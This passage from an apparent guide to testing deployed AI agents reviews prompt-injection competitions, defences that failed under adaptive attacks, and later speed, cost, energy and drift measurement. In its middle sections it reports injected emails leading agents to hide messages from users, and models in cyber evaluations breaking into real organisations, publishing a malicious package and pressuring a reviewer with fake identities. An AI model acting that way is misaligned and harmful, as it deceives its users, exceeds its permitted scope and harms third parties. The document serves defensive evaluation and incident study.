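Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured such rates in a public competition. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, files and web pages that 13 models would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got the agent to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. Success rates ranged from 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If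 attempts were independent, these rates would compound as follows.

| Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | >99.9% | >99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure and copy what works. The competition's successes still rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so the formula is a fair first guess for a crowd of attackers. It is a poor guide to an attacker who already has a working attack. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A newcomer's first attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has about a 1 in 200 chance of success, compared with perhaps 1 in 2 for someone who has bought a proven attack.

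A published success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. The competition's 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so the higher figure leaves out most attempts that had visibly failed.

### What public competitions show about a product

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, larger contest. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, co-sponsored it and helped coordinate the judging. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of cases and indirect ones in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a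 tool, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. A shop could reasonably conclude that its testers should spend more time on the tickets and documents the agent reads than on the chat window. These success rates are per user session, so they aren't comparable with the 2026 figures.

They then ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single query made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten queries the rate approached 100% for most models. Every attack in the set had already worked on some model, so the test measures the danger from a collection of proven attacks.

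Both contests used simulated tools and did not test products that companies had put into service. A shop may have protections that the contests lacked, such as payment code that refuses any refund larger than the order. In the 2026 contest, participants also saw the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, which a real attacker rarely does. But they had only one turn, while a fraudster can keep talking. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against treating them as measures of security in real deployments.

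The ranking of models is better supported than their attack success rates, because most models faced a similar number of attackers and success did not clearly depend on that number. A buyer can use the ranking to choose between models, as long as the tested versions are current. General ability is not a good substitute for the ranking, since its correlation with the attack success rate across the models in the 2026 contest was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant.

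### Defences that passed, then failed

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, using methods suited to each. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success in their designers' own tests, but the new attacks raised the success rate above 90% for most of the 12. One defence repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model does not lose track of the request. The success rate against it was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive search. Attack success against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

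One defence runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request, and raises an alarm if both runs call the same tools. Keeping this defence secret helped a little. Attackers who did not know about it beat it 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken at all, and deliberately set aside the resources an attack would need. A shop may care just as much about those resources, since most fraudsters probably lack the skill and computing power of a research team. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But their results undermine any claim that a system is secure because it blocked a standard list of attacks. Even a strong test cannot prove that a system is secure, so a good result means little unless the testers report how hard they tried.

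Defences that limit what an agent can do, such as the refund cap, are easier to trust because they don't depend on detecting the attack. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict an agent's powers and keep untrusted text from steering its actions.

Meta acknowledges in its safety report that Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant, is also susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks and prompt injections when it works as an agent.

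### When to test again

A new model version is a reason to repeat the tests, since it may or may not resist attacks better than its predecessor. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In the 2025 contest, however, GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

A new tool or permission matters even if the model stays the same, because it changes what a successful attack can do. If the shop lets its agent edit delivery addresses, a prompt injection that used to produce a strange reply can now redirect a parcel.

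Newly published attacks are also a reason to test, even if they target another company's model. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 contest also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A shop should therefore worry most about a new attack on a model known to be robust. Attackers don't announce everything they find, so testers also need a regular schedule. Dziemian and colleagues aim to update their results every quarter through further contests with new scenarios, because fixed benchmarks soon become obsolete.

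### Reports from outsiders

Customers and independent researchers find flaws that a company's own testers miss. To receive their reports, the company needs a public contact address, clear rules on what outsiders may test, and someone responsible for replying. A useful report gives the date, the steps that triggered the flaw and the resulting harm, and leaves out other customers' data.

A report of an attack on an AI system should also say how many times the attack was tried and how many times it worked. Many successful attacks in the 2026 contest failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. An engineer who tries a reported attack once and closes the case when it fails may be dismissing a real flaw.

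Some flaws are in the model itself, so the shop has to report them to the model's provider. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They published only 95 attacks, all against an open model and none effective against the closed ones. Withholding the rest gives developers time to fix the flaws, but customers can't check for themselves whether a particular product is still vulnerable.

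### When the test itself does harm

Developers also test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks. In a typical exercise, the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped such a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, its models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment, run by an outside company called Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake. In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model broke into that company and reached a database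 with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. In the OpenAI case, a made-up target again had the same name as a real site, according to the company's statement as quoted by software developer Willison (2026). Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

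An incident at AISI had a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The most serious was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI detected the traffic through its general security monitoring because it had not set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

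Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it revised that view and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It now attributes the behaviour partly to reasoning biased towards finishing the task and partly to recklessness. It supports this with a test in which it reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the signs were unambiguous.

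According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused its cyber evaluations and resumed them with new controls, including a program that blocks escape attempts before they run. It asks outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same rules. Tests run without internet access by default, and testers check the isolation before every evaluation. They also confirm that the task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task tends to look for a way around it. The instructions must set limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement like "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false. A monitor that knows the scope of the test watches each run and stops it if the model goes beyond that scope.

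AISI says it will now require a specific justification for internet access, build monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. These are the organisations' own accounts of their repairs. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR, an independent evaluator, access to staff and records to investigate Anthropic's incidents.

These precautions also apply to a shop, on a smaller scale. If its red team attacks a refund agent connected to the live payment service, a successful attack pays out real money. The team needs a copy of the system with dummy accounts, blocked outgoing email and invented company names that it has checked don't match real ones.

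## Measuring speed, cost and energy use

A refund agent that is accurate and hard to attack may still be too slow or too expensive to use. Testers measure its efficiency at a stated level of quality, because an agent that refuses every refund within half a second is quick and cheap but fails customers who are owed money.

### Response time and throughput

Response time varies between requests, so testers report at least the median and the 99th percentile, or P99. Half of all requests finish within the median time. *LLM inference metrics*, from the software company Modular's handbook, defines the P99 as the value below which 99% of requests fall. If 980 of 1,000 customers wait 4 seconds and the other 20 wait 90, the mean is 5.7 seconds, which is not how long any customer waited, while the median is 4 seconds and the P99 is 90.

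Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chipmaker NVIDIA defines a request's total response time as the time to the first token plus the time to generate the rest. A refund takes several model calls and lookups, so the shop should time the whole task, from the customer's message to the final reply.

Throughput is the amount of work a system finishes in a given time, such as refunds per hour. Keeping a server busier raises throughput and lowers the cost of each refund, but customers wait longer. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one server handles requests that arrive at random and take a random time to serve. If *S* is the average time to serve a request and *ρ* is the share of time the server is busy, then

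average response time = *S* / (1 − *ρ*).

With *S* at 1 second, customers wait 2 seconds on average when the server is busy half the time, 10 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time and 100 seconds when it is busy 99% of the time. The P99 in this model is about 4.6 times the average, so when the server is busy 90% of the time, one customer in a hundred waits more than 46 seconds.

Language-model servers don't follow the formula exactly, because they interleave many requests. *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a draft circulated through the internet standards body IETF, notes that the speed of each request then depends on how many others are running. The trade-off is still large in practice. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results from November 2026 for the same class of NVIDIA machine, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

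| | 5 requests at once | 1,536 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Total output (tokens per second) | 804 | 48,929 |
| Output per user (tokens per second) | 161 | 32 |
| Wait for first token, exceeded by the slowest 10% | 0.2 s | 9.2 s |

Total output was about 60 times higher under the heavy load, but each user's text arrived five times more slowly. Advertisers would probably quote the heavy-load figure of 48,929, although few shops would run a customer chat under that load. Nexithon Technologies prefers to compare machines by *goodput* per dollar, which counts only the work that meets a stated limit, such as a reply that starts within two seconds.

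### Cost per successful task

Failed runs cost money too, so the total cost of all runs has to be divided by the number of successes. If a run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, then

cost per successful task = *c* / *p*.

An agent that costs $0.10 a run and succeeds half the time costs $0.20 per success. One that costs $0.15 a run and succeeds 90% of the time costs about $0.17 per success, so it is cheaper despite its higher price per run.

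This figure leaves out the cost of fixing failures. If each failure takes $4 of staff time, the first agent costs $0.10 + 0.5 × $4 = $2.10 per request, and the second costs $0.15 + 0.1 × $4 = $0.55. The shop also can't assume that rerunning the agent will succeed. An agent that can't handle gift cards will fail every time, and a run that refunded the wrong amount has already sent the money.

The cost of a run includes every model call, tool fees and any human review. It can vary between runs of the same task, so testers need to average many runs. Long conversations cost more than they appear to because, as NVIDIA (2026) points out, agents carry a growing history from turn to turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole history each turn, it processes 55,000 tokens over ten turns, rather than 10,000. Servers can avoid some of this by reusing earlier computation, and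 a test should record whether they did.

### What MLPerf holds fixed

MLPerf Inference is a widely used set of speed tests run by MLCommons, an engineering consortium. Each test fixes the model, the data, the quality of the answers and the pattern of requests. In the Server scenario, described in MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, requests arrive at random, and the result is the highest arrival rate at which 99% of them meet a time limit. In the Offline scenario, all requests arrive at the start and there is no time limit. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), the paper that introduced the tests, reports that performance can vary drastically between scenarios.

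One test in version 5.1 uses Llama 2 70B, an open model, to answer questions. *Benchmark Suite Results* lists its targets. Answers must score at least 99%, or in a stricter variant 99.9%, of what the model scores at full numerical precision. They must also be more than 90% as long as the reference answers, so that submitters can't gain speed by cutting replies short. The first token must arrive within 2 seconds, and later tokens must average no more than 200 milliseconds each. At those limits, a typical answer of 294 tokens takes about a minute. That is tolerable for someone reading along, but a customer would wait about seven minutes for a reply from an agent that made seven such calls first.

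MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* has a Closed division, in which all submitters use the same model, and an Open division, in which they may change or retrain it. Only Closed results are meant for like-for-like comparison of hardware and software.

Twenty-four organisations took part in the April 2026 round, version 6.0, and five of its eleven data-centre tests were new or updated (MLCommons, 2026). Version 6.1 followed in September with 30 organisations. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) describes that version's new test of a whole document-search system, which finds passages, ranks them and writes an answer. The refund agent looks up policies in a similar way. The announcement of the version 6.1 results gave no prices or energy figures, so Digital Matters warns that any claim about cost per token comes from a vendor. Submitters also tune their software for the test, which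 most buyers won't do.

Even with these rules, results are easy to misread. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found the April results only partly comparable, because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different configurations and each highlighted the results that suited it. In one NVIDIA table, the model GPT-OSS-120B produces 1,096,770 tokens per second in the Server scenario and 1,046,150 in Offline. The same machine should be at least as fast in Offline, which has no time limit, but the table draws on several separate entries, so the two numbers may describe different systems.

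MLCommons has since added MLPerf Endpoints, which it demonstrated in March 2026 and which produced the Vera Rubin results above. The benchmark measures a service across a range of loads and plots the whole curve, so a buyer can look up the load that matches its own traffic. MLCommons accepts results continuously instead of twice a year.

### Energy and where the measurement stops

An energy figure depends on which equipment the tester includes. MLCommons measures the power the entire system draws at the wall during the test. The AI Energy Score, a rating project hosted by Hugging Face, counts only the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the calculation, and runs every test on NVIDIA H100s, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Google's measurement of its own service adds the host computers, idle machines and data-centre overhead.

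Suppose a server's GPUs use 1 watt-hour (Wh) on a task, the rest of the server uses 0.4 Wh, idle machines kept in reserve account for 0.2 Wh, and cooling and other overhead add 10% to the total. The task's measured energy use is then 1 Wh by the first method, 1.4 Wh at the wall, and about 1.8 Wh by the method closest to Google's.

Rated power is a poor substitute for measured energy use. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* relays NVIDIA's claim that its new chip is 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as the previous one, but the new chip is rated at 2,300 watts and the old one at 1,400. If both chips drew their rated power, the new one would do about 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work per unit of energy. NVIDIA had earlier claimed a threefold gain for whole racks. MLCommons doesn't validate rated power, so these figures can't settle which gain is right.

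The AI Energy Score converts a model's measured energy use into a rating of one to five stars. At launch it covered 166 models on ten tasks, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*. The fifth of models that use the least energy on a task get five stars, and the fifth that use the most get one. Hugging Face recalculates the stars at every update of the leaderboard, so a model can lose a star when more efficient models join, even if its own energy use hasn't changed. The watt-hours stay the same as long as the model, task and hardware do. A buyer should therefore note the watt-hours and the date as well as the stars. The stars also depend only on energy use, so a model that gives wrong answers can earn five if it uses little energy.

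### Energy use of deployed services

Google has published the most detailed of the companies' own figures. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) measured energy use across the company's working infrastructure and found that the median text prompt in its Gemini app consumed 0.24 Wh, less than a television uses in nine seconds. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) lists this alongside OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query and Microsoft Research's figure of 0.31 Wh for a median prompt. It treats the three figures only as rough checks, not as a ranking of the companies, because the mix of requests, the definitions and the serving conditions differ or are not fully known.

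The median energy use per answer can be much lower than the average. If nine answers use 0.3 Wh each and one long reasoning answer uses 30 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh and the average is about 3.3 Wh. A university with this mix of queries that multiplied the median by its number of queries would get less than a tenth of its actual electricity use.

*TokWatt* (2026), a database that records what each energy figure includes, shows how much the type of task matters.

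| Task | Reference figure (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 5 |
| Longer chat answer | 2.3 | 0.97–3.2 | 1 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 2 |
| Task delegated to an AI agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

The agent figure is about 440 times the figure for a short answer, but it comes from a single estimate and is of little use for judging a task as small as a refund. The thirtyfold range for reasoning answers is a better reason for the shop to distrust any standard figure per query.

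Results also differ with test conditions. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that public figures for energy per query differ by more than a factor of ten. Many benchmarks don't group requests the way large services do, so they tend to overestimate energy use. Processing more requests together saves energy but can slow each one. Version 3.0 of a leaderboard announced in ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) charts this kind of trade-off between time and energy for reasoning models.

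### Whether savings make a system less robust

A cheaper system isn't necessarily more fragile. In the Princeton tests and the 2026 attack competition, larger or more capable models weren't reliably more consistent or harder to attack. Spending more on a defence doesn't guarantee protection either. The defence that runs an agent twice roughly doubles the model bill, yet it let most adaptive attacks through, while a cap on refunds costs almost nothing.

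Spare capacity shows the conflict between speed and energy use more clearly. Idle machines use energy, so Google includes them in its energy measurements, but a service without spare machines will slow down sharply during a holiday sale. Slow replies cause timeouts, and the retries add to the load.

**Compression** stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. Hardwareluxx credits a four-bit number format with part of the 5.58-fold gain in MLPerf results since version 4.0. MLPerf's quality target limits the resulting loss of quality, but only on average. The Llama 2 test scores answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. ROUGE can miss a reversed meaning, because *Your refund is approved* and *Your refund is not approved* share almost all their words.

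A compressed model can therefore keep its score while changing its decisions. Suppose the original and compressed versions each get 900 of 1,000 saved refund requests right, but the compressed one corrects 40 of the original's mistakes and makes 40 new ones. The shop would find the 40 customers who are worse off only by comparing the two versions request by request.

**Routing** sends easy requests to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one. Suppose the shop sends 80% of requests to a model that costs $0.02 per request instead of $0.15, which saves about $0.10 per request on average. If the cheap model succeeds on 87% of its requests where the expensive one would have managed 90%, the extra failures cost 0.8 × 0.03 × $4, or almost $0.10, in staff time, which cancels nearly all of the saving. A fraudster may also learn to write messages that look easy to reach the weaker model, so security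 testers have to attack each model separately.

**Monitors** add to the cost of every run. In Mohammadi's experiment, the judge that read only the final reply would be cheaper than one that checks each step, but it couldn't detect the hidden faults. Whether a better judge is worth its price depends on the errors it prevents. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and lose $60 each, and a judge catches 90% of them in time but also flags 2% of the correct ones. It saves $0.54 per refund, and having staff check its flags at $4 each costs about $0.12 per refund. The judge is therefore worth running if it costs less than about $0.42 per refund. Checking only one refund in ten cuts these costs by 90%, but misses 90% of the errors the judge would have caught.

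### When to measure again

The shop can calculate response times and costs continuously from its ordinary logs and review them every month. It should also measure them each time it reruns the regression suite, and after any change in prices or hardware, so that the speed and accuracy figures it quotes come from the same version.

Published energy and speed figures go out of date quickly. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Intel's MLPerf results improved by up to 36% between the April and September 2026 rounds, and Hardwareluxx attributes the gain largely to software.

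A monthly report for the refund agent might begin like this, with invented figures:

| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Resolved correctly (checked sample) | 90% | 90% |
| Median time per refund | 9 s | 7 s |
| P99 time per refund | 40 s | 95 s |
| Cost per request | $0.15 | $0.12 |
| Cost per successful refund | $0.17 | $0.13 |

The median and the cost both look good for October, but they don't show that 100 customers waited more than a minute and a half. The provider may have started to run its servers closer to capacity, which the shop could check by looking at what time of day the slow cases occurred.

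The report should also give the exact configuration, the busiest hour's traffic, and a list of what the cost includes. If it gives an energy figure, it should state which equipment the figure covers and whether it was measured or estimated from the number of tokens. It should also give the size of the checked sample, which affects how precise the results are. If staff checked 200 refunds in October, the 90% success rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the cost of a successful refund could be between about $0.13 and $0.14.

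## Watching systems in use: monitoring and drift

The refund agent's monthly report includes the share of refunds resolved correctly, which the shop can't calculate from the ordinary logs. The logs record how long a refund took and what it cost, but not whether the customer should have received it. To keep the figure accurate, the shop has to check real cases, work out whether a worse month is due to more than chance, and decide what to do if it is.

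### From the log to the rollback

Monitoring starts with a log of every request, what the agent looked up and did, and the versions of the model, instructions and documents it used. The shop also needs a baseline, such as the first month after release, when staff checked the results closely.

Some comparisons can be made without knowing the right answers. Pan and colleagues suggest watching the inputs for changes in the kind of text that arrives, and the outputs for changes in how often the system declines to decide or a person overrules it. The shop could also plot the share of lookups that come back empty. None of this proves that a refund was wrong, but if refusals jump from 8% to 14% overnight, staff have a reason to investigate.

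Staff have to read a random sample of cases to find out whether refunds are correct, because customers who were paid too much rarely complain. Radiologists face a similar problem with software that clears normal chest X-rays without a doctor looking at them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared images, because hospitals report too few adverse events to rely on those reports alone.

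The shop also reruns its fixed regression suite, which helps locate the source of a problem. The cases in the suite never change, so a lower score suggests that the system has changed. If the suite score holds steady while the score on the random sample falls, customers or the rules have probably changed.

It is best to set alarm thresholds in advance, to avoid arguments about what counts as poor performance when problems arise. *High Time for Pathology AI*, on software that helps to diagnose disease from tissue samples, recommends defining both warning and stop thresholds. The shop might investigate when accuracy falls below 87%, and send every request to staff if it falls below 80%.

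An investigation should start by checking the measurement. The score may have fallen because a new employee marks more strictly, or because the provider updated the model that acts as judge. If the measurement is sound, staff can look in the log for what changed around the date of the fall. If the shop kept a copy of the old configuration and the provider still offers the old model, staff can then replay some failed cases on the old configuration, and roll back if it gets them right. A rollback won't help if the customers have changed.

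Retraining takes longer, and *High Time for Pathology AI* treats it as an option only after someone has found the root cause. If the cause is a broken data feed, retraining on the new data would fit the model to the fault. An organization that rents its model usually has to correct the instructions or documents it gives the model instead.

### Changed requests and changed answers

Let *x* be a request and *y* the correct decision. *Data drift* is a change in P(*x*), the mix of requests. *Concept drift* is a change in P(*y* | *x*), which decision is correct for a given request. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives a medical example of each. A new laboratory instrument that shifts measured values causes data drift, while a new treatment guideline that changes how those values relate to outcomes causes concept drift.

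A common statistic for data drift is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit scores. Testers sort cases into groups, and for each group *i* they compare its share in the baseline, *b*ᵢ, with its current share, *a*ᵢ:

PSI = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ / *b*ᵢ).

The index is 0 if the shares are the same. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one.

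Suppose 10% of the shop's customers had no receipt in the baseline month, and 20% have none after a holiday sale. The PSI is (0.8 − 0.9) ln(0.8/0.9) + (0.2 − 0.1) ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.08, which is too small to matter under the rule of thumb. But if the agent handles 95% of requests with a receipt correctly and only 45% of those without, its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The agent hasn't changed, but it now gets more of the requests it handles badly. A PSI threshold is therefore useful only if the shop also knows how accurate the agent is in each group.

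The index can also miss concept drift. If the shop cuts its returns window from 30 days to 14, a return request on day 20 looks the same as before, but the correct answer is now no. An agent that still follows the old policy gets all such requests wrong, while the PSI stays at 0. Detecting the error requires someone who knows the new rule or a test set with updated answers.

### How many cases, and how many false alarms

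Suppose the shop knows from long experience that its agent is right 90% of the time, and wants to notice a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall. The number of cases staff need to check is

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²,

where *p*₀ is 0.90 and *p*₁ is 0.85. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is about 250 cases, and the alarm goes off if the agent gets fewer than about 87% of them right. If the 90% is itself an estimate from a sample of the same size, the shop needs about 540 cases from each period.

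If the shop ran this test every day, it would get about 18 false alarms a year (0.05 × 365) even if nothing changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore them. Limiting false alarms to one a year takes a stricter threshold and about 515 cases a day. The shop could check fewer cases by drawing a fresh sample of 250 only after an alarm and acting only if that sample fails too. This also leaves about one false alarm a year, but it lowers the chance of catching a real fall on any given day from 80% to 64%.

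Even 250 cases a day is too many for this shop to check, since it handles only about 330 refunds a day. Checking 250 cases once a month would cover only 2.5% of refunds.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they tend to cluster. One outdated policy page can produce thirty wrong refunds in an afternoon. Pan and colleagues found such clustering in 479 reports of self-driving test cars leaving autonomous mode on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They calculated each company's rate of reports per mile driven. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, and under the usual assumption of independent events this was close to statistically significant. But the counts varied about twice as much as that assumption allows, and once they corrected for this, the trend was indistinguishable from zero. The declines for Cruise and Pony AI were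 still distinguishable from zero after the correction. If the shop's errors clustered to the same degree, it would need about 500 cases rather than 250.

### Medical systems after release

Hospitals have some of the best records for studying AI in use, because they eventually learn what happened to most patients. A well-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

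In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the developer's figures. The AUROC measures how often a patient with the condition gets a higher score than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUROCs in outside tests of this version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. These tests show that a hospital could not rely on results from elsewhere, but they compared places rather than dates, so they are not evidence that the model got worse over time.

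Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version ran silently alongside it, so the team could compare both on the same patients. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, while the old one's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

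The sites still differed a great deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new model's alert threshold had to be 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

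To see change over time, researchers have to follow the same system in the same place. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds during that time.

| System and what it predicts | AUROC before release | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward | Calibration slope before release | Months 0–5 | Month 6 onward |
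|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sudden deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread about as widely as actual risks. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so actual risk differs less between high- and low-scoring patients than predicted. In Systems A and B, the slope fell within six months while the AUROC barely moved. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have kept sending alerts based on inaccurate risk estimates.

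The declines were associated mainly with missing and late data, and had little or no measurable association with patients' age or other characteristics. In Systems A and B, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly missing when the model made its prediction.

The study has one author, covers one organisation and does not name the systems, so outsiders can't check it. It also left out any system that staff retrained or adjusted, so it describes only tools that nobody maintained. Successful alerts may also explain part of the decline. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the predicted emergency never happens, and the records count the alert as false. Kopanitsa acknowledges that a system's use can influence the recorded outcomes.

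Four systems are too few to show how common such declines are. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites research that found degradation over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but cautions that this figure is not an estimate of the share of medical tools that will get worse.

### Language models under an unchanged name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the most cited early study of change in language models, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, which is close to chance. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task, and GPT-4 improved at questions that require several pieces of knowledge. An overall score could have hidden these opposite changes, so a company has to monitor the tasks it uses a model for.

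Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a larger reversal two years later. They had a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas talk to ChatGPT models for 20 turns, starting from 14 openings. A grader counted harmful behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, and helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In August 2025, the programming interface (API) version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed under the same model name.

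The comparison is limited because the August conversations came from an earlier benchmark that one team member had built, there were only 14 openings, and its grader was itself a language model. But GPT-4o, tested in the same way, had about the same results in both months, which makes a difference in method a less likely explanation. The model name also ended in "latest", and a provider can point such a name to a new version at any time. A shop that wants stability should use a name tied to a fixed version, if its provider offers one.

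Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o directed users to outside help 40 times as often in the ordinary chat window as through the API. The shop should therefore run its checks through the interface its customers use, even though API tests are easier to automate.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that none of these studies states how small a change it could have detected. Kaplan proposes calibrating such a test like a laboratory scale. The tester compares two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, then measures models with deliberate changes of known size.

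To try this, Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. The test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points in the models' behaviour. Most of the random variation came from the models rather than the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. The change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, such as seeking extra resources, and a single overall score would have missed it.

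One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A company that tests with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money could release a fault that its tests missed.

Kaplan altered these two small models on purpose, so the results don't show how often providers' updates cause such drift. Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after a change. That works only while the judge itself stays the same, so the shop should also keep the judge on one version, or have the new judge regrade the old answers.

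### What practitioners say is missing

In March 2026, NIST published Rao and colleagues' report on monitoring, AI 800-4. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a larger consortium. These figures add up to 216 people, but Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250.

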